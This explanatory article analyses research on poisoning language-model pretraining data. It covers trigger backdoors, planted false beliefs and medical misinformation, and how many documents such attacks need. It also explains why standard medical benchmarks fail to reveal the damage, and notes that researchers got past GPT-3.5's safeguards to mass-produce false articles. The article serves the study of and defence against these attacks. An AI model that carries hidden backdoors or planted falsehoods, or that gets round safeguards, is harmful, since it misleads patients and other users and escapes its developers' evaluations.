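# Injecting small fractions of false claims into language model pretraining data

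## What does it mean to poison pretraining data with false claims?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training text so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are exposed to poisoning because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers study the risk by adding a small, known amount of false or malicious text to a training collection (a corpus), training a model on it, and comparing that model with one trained without the added text.

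### How a model learns from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as the four pieces D, EEP, SEE and K. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. Over a whole passage the quantity to minimise is

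$$-\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token. This is the loss, and it is large when the text contains a token that the model had rated improbable.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The tallest mountain in the world is Mont Blanc", where "Mont Blanc" is, for simplicity, one token. If the model gives that token a probability of 1%, the loss there is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 50%, the loss drops to about 0.7. The same probabilities would give the same losses if the page said "Mount Everest", because the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the text on the page, not on whether that text is true.

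Most corpora contain both sentences. If a fraction $q$ of the relevant passages name Mont Blanc and the rest name Everest, a model that gives Mont Blanc the probability $p$ has an average loss of $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. Without other information, the best-fitting model repeats the error as often as the corpus does. Real models can also use other information, such as the style of a page or related facts elsewhere in the corpus, so this is only a baseline. It does explain why frequency matters so much. *PretrainRL* (2026) treats the uneven frequency of facts in training text as a primary source of false answers.

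Pretraining may favor true statements because they fit together, but this advantage can disappear when the false statements are also consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. He measured how much probability the correct solution received relative to all the wrong solutions his error generator could have written. A model that simply copied the frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model of 86 million parameters and had no clear advantage in smaller ones. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, so the models learned the false rule about as well as the correct one. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall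 below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. One false rule, constructed differently, was less successful, with the correct solution getting 55.6% at the largest model size. These were tiny models doing algebra, but the results are a reason to doubt that the training objective will filter out poison, because an attacker's documents will normally all repeat the same falsehood.

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Later training stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example questions with the answers the developer wants. Preference training follows, often as direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the one marked better. Post-training reduces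 some errors that a model picked up from its corpus. Kalai and colleagues give common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples. Experiments can test whether it also removes errors that somebody planted on purpose.

### Backdoors and belief manipulation

Experimenters have planted two distinct kinds of content in pretraining data, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tests both. The paper assumes an attacker who can insert documents into the corpus but can't choose when they appear in training, doesn't know the model's design, and can't influence post-training.

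A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger string. For one of their backdoors, Zhang and colleagues wrote imitation chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. A model that learns this behaviour answers questions normally when the trigger is absent and produces gibberish when it is present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put the trigger on its own web pages to stop AI search tools that retrieve those pages from producing sensible answers from them.

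Belief manipulation is poisoning that changes what a model says on a subject for every user, without needing a trigger in the prompt. "Belief" here is shorthand for what the model tends to answer, and the experiments don't depend on whether it believes anything. The imitation chats contained ordinary questions comparing two things, and the assistant always favoured the one the attacker had chosen. In the factual comparisons, this was always the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc was taller than Everest, the hippopotamus was heavier than the elephant, or Yahoo handled more daily searches than Google. Zhang and colleagues did the same with commercial products, such as HP printers over Epson printers. If such an attack works, anyone who asks about the two mountains is more likely to be told that Mont Blanc is taller. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) also distinguishes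 attacks that need an activation cue from false documents that need none.

The difference matters because of what else is in the corpus. An attacker can invent a trigger string that occurs nowhere else on the web, so that every passage containing it continues with gibberish. In the terms used above, $q$ is then 1 however much clean text surrounds the poison. For a false claim about Everest, $q$ also depends on how much true text people have written about Everest. If there are 1,700 false articles and 170,000 true ones, $q$ is about 1%. If the subject is obscure and there are only 170 true ones, $q$ is about 91%. These figures are illustrations, and the reasoning is an inference from the training objective, with the simplifications already mentioned. Still, it gives a good reason not to assume that changing an answer about a well-documented fact takes the same number of documents as creating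 a backdoor.

Backdoors and false claims also differ in how a developer might find them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has almost no chance of typing it by accident. Anyone who asks about the right subject can find a false claim, but a corpus covers so many subjects that a tester may not think to ask about that one.

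### Poisoning rate and poison count

Studies report the size of an attack in two ways. The poisoning rate is the percentage of training tokens that are poisoned. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents.

Converting between a poisoning rate and a number of poisoned documents requires the size of the corpus and the average length of a poisoned document. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.001% means 1 million poisoned tokens. If each poisoned article is 600 tokens long, the attacker needs about 1,700 articles.

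These numbers are close to those of a real experiment. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into The Pile, a popular open training corpus. They report that their false articles averaged 600 tokens and that the training runs for their larger models covered 104.7 billion tokens.

Whether poisoning depends on the rate or the number of poisoned articles matters more as models grow, because larger models usually train on more text. Many experiments use Chinchilla-optimal training, meaning about 20 tokens per parameter, a 2022 estimate of the best use of a fixed amount of computing. By that rule, a model with 5 billion parameters needs 100 billion tokens, and one with 50 billion parameters needs a trillion. An attacker who must hold the rate at 0.001% needs about 1,700 articles for the first model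 and 17,000 for the second. If 1,700 articles are enough for both, the rate for the larger model falls to 0.0001% and the attacker does no extra work. At the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their attacks, a trillion-token corpus would need a billion poisoned tokens, or roughly 1.7 million articles of this length.

A poisoning rate doesn't measure how much true text a false claim has to compete with, because it is a fraction of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with the claim. A rate of 0.001% may be negligible for a subject that fills millions of pages, but the same amount of false text about a rarely mentioned drug could outweigh everything else the corpus contains about it. When Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, those related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, while the names of specific medications were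 among the rarest.

### Where the false text can enter

The most direct test is to poison pretraining from scratch. The model starts with random parameters and trains on a mix of true and false text from the beginning, as it would if an attacker had planted pages on the web before a developer collected them. This takes a lot of compute because every condition needs its own pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues did pretrain from scratch, but they used only about 5% of the data in the training run they were imitating, and they call their work an approximation of what companies do.

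Continued pretraining takes less compute than pretraining from scratch. The experimenter takes a model that someone else has trained and resumes next-token training on new text that includes the poison. Souly and colleagues did this in some of their experiments, resuming the training of an open Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point. Tian and Rizoiu continued the training of finished models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A finished model has presumably already learned that the capital is Paris, so an experiment like theirs measures how easily false claims replace a learned answer. That may be easier or harder than preventing the model from learning the answer in the first place. The extra training can also lower accuracy even when the new text is true. In one comparison, Tian and Rizoiu found that accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam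 fell by 4.39 percentage points after training on false capitals, but matched training on the true capitals produced a drop within 0.31 points of that. Without the truthful control, a reader would have attributed the whole drop to the falsehoods.

False or malicious text can also enter during fine-tuning, when the model trains on a much smaller set of example conversations. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when they were followed by a trigger, mixing the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. This attack requires a different kind of access, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it is less practical than poisoning pretraining data because developers often check their post-training data by hand. Souly and colleagues point out, however, that some of that data comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

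People often cite experiments on one of these stages as evidence about another. Sometimes this is deliberate, as in the "sleeper agents" work of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which installed backdoors by fine-tuning and then tested whether safety training removed them. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may approximate an attack on pretraining, but they suspect that training from scratch behaves quite differently from fine-tuning a finished model. People can also mistake evidence about backdoors for evidence about beliefs. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates how many web pages an attacker would have to tamper with to reach the number of documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor. The paper describes that number correctly, but a reader thinking about propaganda could easily conclude that the same number of documents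 would change a model's account of a war or an election, which the backdoor experiments didn't test.

### Planted text and ordinary error

Large corpora contain many factual errors that a pretrained model may reproduce, a problem Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". The training objective treats a sincere mistake and a planted lie in the same way. But an attacker can choose a neglected subject and publish hundreds of documents that agree with each other, whereas careless errors about a date or a dosage tend to differ from one another. Popular misconceptions are consistent and widely repeated, like planted claims, though nobody wrote them with a training run in mind.

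Some of the text used as poison in these experiments was originally written for other Facebook users. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In the update behind that claim, police had reported that 183 people faced legal action, 24 of whom were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

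A false answer doesn't show that a model saw false text. Kalai and colleagues argue that even models trained on an error-free corpus would make things up. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, for example, they expect a pretrained model to give wrong dates for at least 20% of the birthdays. A poisoning experiment therefore needs a clean model, trained in the same way, to compare its false answers with the poisoned model's.

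Attackers have deliberately poisoned other systems. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Microsoft took down in 2016 after less than 24 hours of interaction with Twitter users, along with mass emailing campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and a batch of doctored samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, so attackers could poison them by sending them bad data. None of these cases involved the pretraining corpus of a large language model.

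The evidence on pretraining comes mostly from experiments, three of which made the subject widely known. Zhang and colleagues tested whether planted beliefs and backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation and found that the model became more likely to produce harmful medical errors. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor at every model size they tried.

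## What happened when 0.001% of training tokens were medical misinformation?

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber and colleagues first replaced 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens with false medical articles. They then tested smaller doses, including 0.001%, to see when the effect would disappear. Despite the paper's title, the models they poisoned were small, general ones that they trained from scratch on The Pile. They did not put misinformation into GPT-4 or LLaMA 2, although the summary from NYU Langone, the medical centre where Eric Oermann and his team did the work, gives that impression.

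### The false articles and the models

The team chose three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they picked 20 concepts in each. They targeted ten concepts per field with misinformation and kept the other ten as controls, to see whether the damage spread to concepts they hadn't targeted.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 false articles for each attacked concept, or 50,000 per field and 150,000 in all. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that generating them all took 24 hours. The articles imitated medical research papers but contradicted accepted practice. NYU Langone describes one, a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. OpenAI had safeguards against this kind of request, but Alber and colleagues got past them without needing a systematic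 method. Each set of 50,000 articles cost less than $100, or under a fifth of a cent per article.

The models in this first experiment had 1.3 billion parameters and a design similar to GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Each training step processed a batch of 1,048,576 tokens. In the poisoned runs, the training program drew some of that text at random from the false articles instead of The Pile, on average 5,242 tokens per batch at the 0.5% rate and 10,484 at the 1% rate. Each model trained for 30,000 steps, or 31.4 billion tokens, a little more than the Chinchilla-optimal 26 billion for its size. One model was clean and six were poisoned, which fits one poisoned model for each field at each rate.

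These were large doses. At the 0.5% rate, a model trained on about 157 million tokens of false text, while 50,000 articles of 600 tokens each total only 30 million. If each model received the articles for one field, it saw each article about five times at the 0.5% rate and about ten times at the 1% rate.

### How they measured harm

A pretrained model continues text, so the researchers prompted it with the beginnings of sentences. For a drug such as metoprolol, the prompts would be "metoprolol is", "metoprolol symptoms", "metoprolol risks", "metoprolol treatment" and "metoprolol diagnosis". They varied the wording with synonyms from a large medical vocabulary. They also sampled tokens with some randomness, so that the same prompt could produce different passages, and required at least 30 new tokens per passage.

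People then read the passages and judged whether each one could harm a patient. According to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a *New Scientist* article, medical experts read 5,400 passages from the six poisoned models, which would be 900 per model if split evenly. Tian and Rizoiu describe the assessment as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers didn't know which model had produced each passage.

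A model with 1.3 billion parameters will often produce text that is vague, irrelevant or wrong but harmless, so a harm rate of a few percent doesn't mean the other answers were good. The harm judgements are also the study's only evidence of damage, because the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

### Harm beyond the attacked concepts

The poisoned models in the first experiment produced more harmful passages than the clean one, even at the 0.5% rate. According to the *New Scientist* article that Kowatek reposted, the poisoned models' output included flat denials that covid-19 vaccines and antidepressants work, and recommendations to treat asthma with metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure.

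Alber and colleagues write that the poisoned models also "surprisingly generated more harmful content than the baseline" on the control concepts, which none of the false articles were about. The passage appears in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a partial repost of an Ars Technica article.

The false articles could have affected the control concepts in at least two ways. An article that makes false claims about one drug is likely to mention others, for instance as worse alternatives, so the articles may have mentioned some of the control concepts. The models may also have learned a manner of writing. GPT-3.5 wrote all the articles to similar instructions, and they all sounded like research but contradicted standard medicine. A model trained on tens of thousands of them, several times each, may well continue other medical prompts in the same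 way. The harm would be real in both cases, but we would expect it to reach subjects that the false articles never mention only if the models had learned the manner of writing.

Alber and colleagues compared their poisoned models with one trained on the ordinary Pile, but not with one trained on *accurate* GPT-3.5 articles about the same concepts. That second control would have separated the effect of the falsehoods from the effect of adding so much text in one style. Such a control accounted for nearly all of the exam accuracy that Tian and Rizoiu's model lost after false training. But their model was losing things it had already learned, whereas Alber and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. It's also hard to see why accurate articles about neurosurgery would make a model's medical text more dangerous. So the style and amount of added text probably don't explain the result, but without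 the control the cause isn't settled.

Models did worse on concepts that the poison had not attacked at doses of 0.5% and 1%, which are at least 500 times the 0.001% rate. The prompts in the vaccine test were all about vaccines, so that test could not show whether 0.001% poison made a model unreliable about medicine in general. People often attach the broader result to the 0.001% figure anyway. Tangermann's headline, for example, is that at 0.001% "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised".

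### The vaccine test

To test the lower rates, the team used misinformation about vaccines only and trained larger models. These had 4 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 steps on 104.7 billion tokens. At a rate of 0.001%, a batch of a million tokens contains about ten tokens of false text on average. Since an article is hundreds of tokens long, the great majority of training steps included no false text.

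The prompts were again fragments, but this time there were ten. They included "side effects of" followed by a vaccine's name, and the name followed by "safety", "dangers" or "may cause".

According to the Ars Technica article that Kowatek reposted, more than 7% of answers were harmful or wrong when 0.001% of training tokens were misinformation, and more than 10% were at 0.01%. Neither that article nor TechSpot's gives the size of the model behind each percentage, so the two may not be directly comparable. Still, cutting the misinformation by 90% seems to have reduced the share of harmful or wrong answers by much less than 90%.

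In the most quoted result, which Tangermann reproduces in the researchers' own words, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This took 2,000 articles, or about 1,500 pages, which cost US$5 to write. At the same rate, the researchers estimated a cost of under $100 for a model with 70 billion parameters. These figures cover only the writing. An actual attacker would also have to publish the articles and get them into somebody's training corpus, whereas the researchers inserted them directly.

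### Does 4.8 percent mean percentage points?

The reported 4.8% increase in harmful passages could be relative or in percentage points. If 7% of the clean model's passages were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise that to only about 7.3%. An increase of 4.8 percentage points could be a rise from 2.5% to 7.3%, almost three times as many harmful passages. Later literature mostly repeats the ambiguity. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) write in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that harmful completions "increased by 4.8%", and the *New Scientist* article has "an almost 5 per cent increase".

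Fortunately Carew, in a digest for physicians, gives a P value for the comparison, 0.03836. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the poison had no effect, and it depends on how many passages the reviewers read. That makes it possible to work backwards. Suppose the researchers used a one-tailed z-test for proportions, which is what they describe using when they compared remedies. With $n$ passages from each model, harmful shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\bar p$ the average of the two, the test statistic is

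$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}},$$

and a P value of 0.038 corresponds to $z \approx 1.77$.

- For a rise from 2.5% to 7.3%, $n$ comes out at about 130 passages per model.
- For a rise from 7.0% to 7.3%, it comes out at about 37,000 passages per model.
- Even if half of the clean model's passages had been harmful, a relative rise of 4.8% would have required about 2,700 passages per model.

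(With a two-tailed test, these numbers would all be a little over a third higher.)

Alber and colleagues say they reviewed "hundreds of passages" by hand. The 4.8 figure is therefore almost certainly in percentage points, although this is inferred from the reconstruction here and not stated explicitly. If the 4.8 points and the "over 7%" refer to the same model, the clean model's rate was between 2% and 3%, and the poisoned data roughly tripled it.

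The evidence for the exact number is weak. The P value of 0.038 is only slightly below the conventional limit of 0.05. At these rates, 130 passages would include about three harmful ones if they came from the clean model and nine or ten if they came from the poisoned one. The result would have changed if the reviewers had judged a few passages differently.

A z-test on passages also ignores chance differences between training runs. Two models trained on the same clean text will differ somewhat if their training starts from different random numbers. Tian and Rizoiu trained a second clean model to find out how much two clean models disagree. Alber and colleagues' first experiment had only one clean model, and the z-test can't distinguish a model that is worse because of the poison from one that is worse by chance. This weakens the headline result, but the result is still believable because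 the reported rate was higher at ten times the dose, and the models in the first experiment, with far more passages, also got worse. The claim that small amounts of vaccine misinformation increase harmful output is better supported than the figure of 4.8.

### 0.001% of what?

All of the false text in the vaccine test was about vaccines, and most of The Pile isn't, so false text made up more than 0.001% of the training text about vaccines.

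TechSpot reports that the 60 concepts in the first experiment appear in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. That averages 0.075% per concept, or somewhat more because many documents mention several, so I round it to 0.1%. If vaccines come up about as often as the average concept, and the documents are of ordinary length, then replacing 0.001% of all training text with false text about vaccines made around 1% of the vaccine text false, a thousand times the overall rate. If vaccines come up ten times as often, the share was still 0.1%.

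Even this is probably too low, because it counts every document that mentions a vaccine, and most of them take no position on whether vaccines are dangerous. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched open training corpora for documents that mention vaccines in connection with autism, and had GPT-4o classify a sample as supporting the link, opposing it or neither. They estimate that about 46,000 documents in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, support the link, which is 31% of those that take a side.

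That works out to about 2,000 supporting documents per 100 billion tokens, the same density as the false articles in the 0.001% vaccine test, so the attack was about as large as the web's existing support for one popular myth. If an attacker added 2,000 articles per 100 billion tokens to a corpus like Dolma, all claiming that vaccines cause autism, the supporting share would rise from 31% to about 47%, and about a quarter of the documents taking a side would be the attacker's. These estimates are rough, since Jia and colleagues classified at most 100 documents per claim and Alber's articles weren't all about autism. Still, given the size of the attack, it isn't very surprising that the poison had an effect.

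Jia and colleagues also found, in tests of 12 disputed medical claims, that the proportion of documents supporting a claim was a better predictor of whether a model would repeat it than the number of supporting documents. The claims with the highest proportions were that fluoridated water increases cancer risk and that magnets help arthritis. None of the three models whose training data they could search denied either claim. This is a correlation across a dozen claims, not an experiment, but it is what one would expect from the training objective.

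The shares in the first experiment were much larger. Ten attacked concepts divided 0.5% or 1% of all tokens between them, so each received 0.05% or 0.1%. Against true text of about 0.1%, a third to a half of everything mentioning an attacked concept would have been false. (TechSpot writes that the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the "relevant information", which would be a far weaker attack. The number of tokens per batch shows that they meant 0.5% or 1% of the whole corpus.)

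The 0.001% result still holds up as a description of an attack, because a real attacker would also concentrate on one subject. But it doesn't imply that a corpus will harm a model whenever 0.001% of it is false. Every web corpus must contain far more falsehood than that, spread across many subjects and mixed with corrections.

### Fragments, small models and no chatbot training

Prompts such as "MMR vaccine dangers" are fragments for the model to complete, unlike the questions people ask a doctor. Six of the ten vaccine prompts mention risks, side effects, dangers, safety or what the vaccine "may cause". Nothing in the prompts is meant to trick the model, so Artsi and colleagues go too far in calling them adversarial, but they do lead it towards the part of the subject where misinformation is most common. A web page that contains the phrase "vaccine dangers" is more likely than most to be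 hostile to vaccines, and a pretrained model continues text the way such pages do.

The comparison between clean and poisoned models is still valid despite this objection, because the clean model received the same kinds of prompts. But the 7% is not a reliable estimate of how often a patient would get a harmful answer. Jia and colleagues found that the form of the question alone makes a large difference, even in chatbot-style models that nobody had deliberately poisoned. When they asked whether there was any evidence for a disputed claim, 10% of the answers supported it, compared with 31% when the question assumed the claim was true, such as how vaccines cause autism.

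The lack of post-training is a more serious limitation when applying the results to products like ChatGPT. Post-training might remove some of the planted claims, hide them, or leave them intact. Alber and colleagues tried a few remedies, including fine-tuning on medical questions and answers, and found no significant improvement. However, they note that their models weren't instruction-tuned and that results might differ for models that were. Their study is therefore evidence about what pretraining leaves in a model, but it doesn't establish that the same fraction of misinformation would corrupt a finished medical chatbot.

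It's less clear how model size affects the result. A model with 4 billion parameters is small, and a larger one might be harder to mislead because it has learned more true medicine. But larger models are also better at learning things that come up rarely. Jia and colleagues tested models on the abbreviations that doctors use in clinical notes, many of which are scarce online. Among LLaMA models trained on the same corpus, accuracy rose from 54% with 7 billion parameters to 71% with 65 billion, and the larger ones coped better with the rarer terms. If that ability extends to rare falsehoods, size offers no protection. The vaccine test doesn't show which possibility is right, so more evidence is needed before concluding that large models are either vulnerable or resistant.

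Carew calls the use of a single training dataset a significant limitation, but it may matter less than it sounds. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical research, so the false articles were mixed with an unusually large amount of sound medical writing. False articles would presumably have a larger effect in a corpus of only web pages.

### No safe dose found

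The smallest dose at which Alber and colleagues report a significant increase in harm is 0.001%, but this isn't a threshold. With about 130 passages per model, and 2% or 3% of the clean model's passages harmful, a difference has to be around 4.5 percentage points to be significant. The increase at 0.001% was only just large enough. If a smaller dose had raised the harmful share by two points, the test would most likely have missed it. Detecting an increase of that size even half the time would have taken more than 450 passages from each model.

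The study provides no evidence on whether misinformation below 0.001% of training tokens is safe or harmful. In a corpus of this size, 0.0001% would be about 200 articles and would cost 50 cents.

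## Why did standard medical benchmarks not notice?

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that the poisoned models matched the clean ones on benchmarks routinely used for medical models, even though they produced more harmful passages. A benchmark scores each model on a fixed set of questions with known answers. NYU Langone describes the result as unexpected, but a visible drop in scores would have been more surprising, given what the tests contain and how the researchers scored them.

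Alber and colleagues used these tests:

| Test | Content | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams, English part | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts | 500 |
| MMLU, two medical subjects | Clinical knowledge and professional medicine | 272 and 265 |
| LAMBADA | Stories with the last word missing | 5,153 |
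| HellaSwag | Everyday situations to continue plausibly | 10,042 |

LAMBADA and HellaSwag can show that a model has lost its general language ability, but a model that has learned falsehoods about vaccines can still predict the last word of a story. PubMedQA covers medicine, but each question comes with the abstract that answers it, so the model relies more on reading than on memory. Of these benchmarks, MedQA, MedMCQA and the MMLU subjects depend most on medical facts learned in pretraining.

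### Scoring a multiple-choice question

For each exam question, the researchers computed the probability the model gave to each option and took the most probable one as its answer, rather than having the model write an answer.

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list. Suppose a model has learned nothing that helps it answer a four-option question, and gives 40% probability to whichever option comes first and 20% to each of the others. It will always pick option A and be right whenever A is correct. The options can appear in 24 orders, and each comes first in six of them, so averaging over all 24 gives every option 25%. Alber and colleagues scored their models this way as well as in the default order. With the default order alone, a poisoned model could have scored differently from a clean one just because it favoured a different position.

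However, the exam score counts only the option the model rates most likely. Suppose the clean model gives the correct option a probability of 45% and a false claim 20%, and poisoning changes these to 35% and 30%. The correct option still ranks first, so the exam score stays the same. If both models drew their answers at random from these probabilities, the false claim would appear in 20% of the clean model's answers and 30% of the poisoned model's. The readers who judged harm saw randomly drawn text, so they could have noticed a change that didn't affect the exam score.

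### How large a drop would have been visible?

An exam score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the exam. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 30% accuracy on the 1,273 MedQA questions, the standard error of a model's score is about 1.3 percentage points. If poisoning turned ten correct answers into wrong ones, the score would fall by 0.8 points, which is less than one standard error. Comparing two models adds the uncertainty of both, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. A difference has to be about 3.6 points, or 45 questions, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is about 2 points, or 82 questions, on MedMCQA and almost 8 points on each of the MMLU subjects.

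This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question, because an unusually hard set of questions then affects both equally. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this method can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. If the poison changed ten answers from right to wrong and left the rest unchanged, the paired comparison would detect it easily, since ten changes would all go in the same direction by chance only about once in 500 times.

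Two separately trained models disagree on many questions for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Suppose exactly one model answers correctly on 300 MedQA questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about $\sqrt{300}$, or 17 questions, so ten extra mistakes would be hard to detect.

Random variation between training runs can also hide the effect of a change in the data. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. They argue that one dataset should be judged better than another only if changing the dataset makes a larger difference than changing the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual sampling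 error.

"Matched" can only mean that any drop was too small for these tests to detect. Showing that two models are equally good requires a different test: the experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then shows that the real difference is smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind and also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't find differences where there are none.

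### Few questions about the attacked subject

Medical exams cover the whole of medicine, but an attack may target only one subject. If 1% of the MedQA questions were about vaccines, that would be 13 questions, and an unpoisoned model with 30% accuracy would get about four of them right. A poisoned model that got all 13 wrong would score 0.3 percentage points lower. Even if vaccines made up 5% of the exam, the loss would be 1.5 points, less than half the smallest difference that comparing the two models' scores could detect.

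A multiple-choice question can detect a false claim only if the claim is also among the options. A question about when to give a vaccine might offer four different ages. A model that has learned that the vaccine causes autism can still choose the right age, because the exam writers didn't design the wrong options to test for the attacker's claim.

In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how damage on one topic can barely change a benchmark's overall score, although they poisoned fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on 125 questions about fever with wrong answers and false explanations, mixed with 1,300 correct examples on other subjects. They tested it on the Chinese part of MedQA, where 183 of 3,426 questions (5.3%) mention fever. Accuracy on those questions fell from 79.8% to 71.6%, a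 loss of 15 questions. By itself, this would have lowered the overall score by only 0.4 points.

The overall score fell from 82.0% to 78.5%, mostly because the model also got worse on questions that don't mention fever. The poison may not have caused about one point of that drop, since training on the 1,300 correct examples alone lowered the score to 81.0%. The 8.2-point drop on fever questions is imprecise because there were only 183 of them. It is about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

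Dilution is a good explanation for a narrow attack like the one on vaccines. It fits Alber's first experiment less well, because the harm in that experiment extended to the control concepts. If those models had become worse at medicine in general, the damage should have affected a large part of each exam, even though few questions covered the attacked concepts.

### Scores close to guessing

A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. If it can answer a fraction $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, it scores $k+(1-k)/4$. A score of 30% therefore means it can answer less than 7% of the questions without guessing, or about 85 of the 1,273 in MedQA. Guessing on those too would lower its score by only 5 points, and guessing on half of them would lower it by 2.5 points, which would probably go unnoticed.

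Alber's models probably did poorly on MedMCQA, since larger models did too. The survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) gives scores of 23% to 26% for Meta's LLaMA-7B, which is no better than guessing, and 30% to 34% for Llama 2-7B, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Both models have more than five times as many parameters as the models in Alber's first experiment, and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, over 60 times as many as those models were trained on.

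This is a strong explanation for the missing drop, and it can account for the first experiment even if the damage there was broad. But it doesn't carry over to current models of the same size. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested MedGemma 4B, a Google medical model the same size as Alber's larger models. It scored 85.6% on MedQA and 73.0% on a sample of MedMCQA. MedGemma has a lot of medical knowledge to lose, so a general decline would show in its scores. Alber's benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that somebody could make a modern medical model broadly unreliable without lowering its exam scores, though damage to one subject would still be easy to hide.

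A model can also score well above chance and show no damage. When Xie and colleagues repeated the fever attack on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, its accuracy on fever questions didn't fall, even with 500 false examples. They suggest that the model knew little medicine to begin with and that the correct examples in the training data made up for the false ones, but it had started at 62.3% on a five-option exam, where guessing gives 20%. Its accuracy had room to fall, so the poison may not have worked in this case.

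### Choosing an answer and writing one

A model that can pick the right answer from a list may not be able to produce it unaided. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 models the same 2,576 questions with and without answer options, and used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to grade the written answers. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Guessing explains only part of the difference. If the models had known 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, they would have scored about 63%. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a similar gap for diagnoses across seven models, with 76.9% correct with options and 57.0% without.

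The answer options evidently can help a model even when it hasn't seen the question. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview picked the correct answer 35.6% of the time when given only the four options. In medical ethics it managed 46.8%, partly because phrases such as "informed consent" tend to appear in correct answers. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports that scores drop substantially when "None of the above" replaces the correct option. A model may therefore be eliminating options that look wrong without establishing that the remaining one is true. A model trained on false claims about vaccines could still use these clues.

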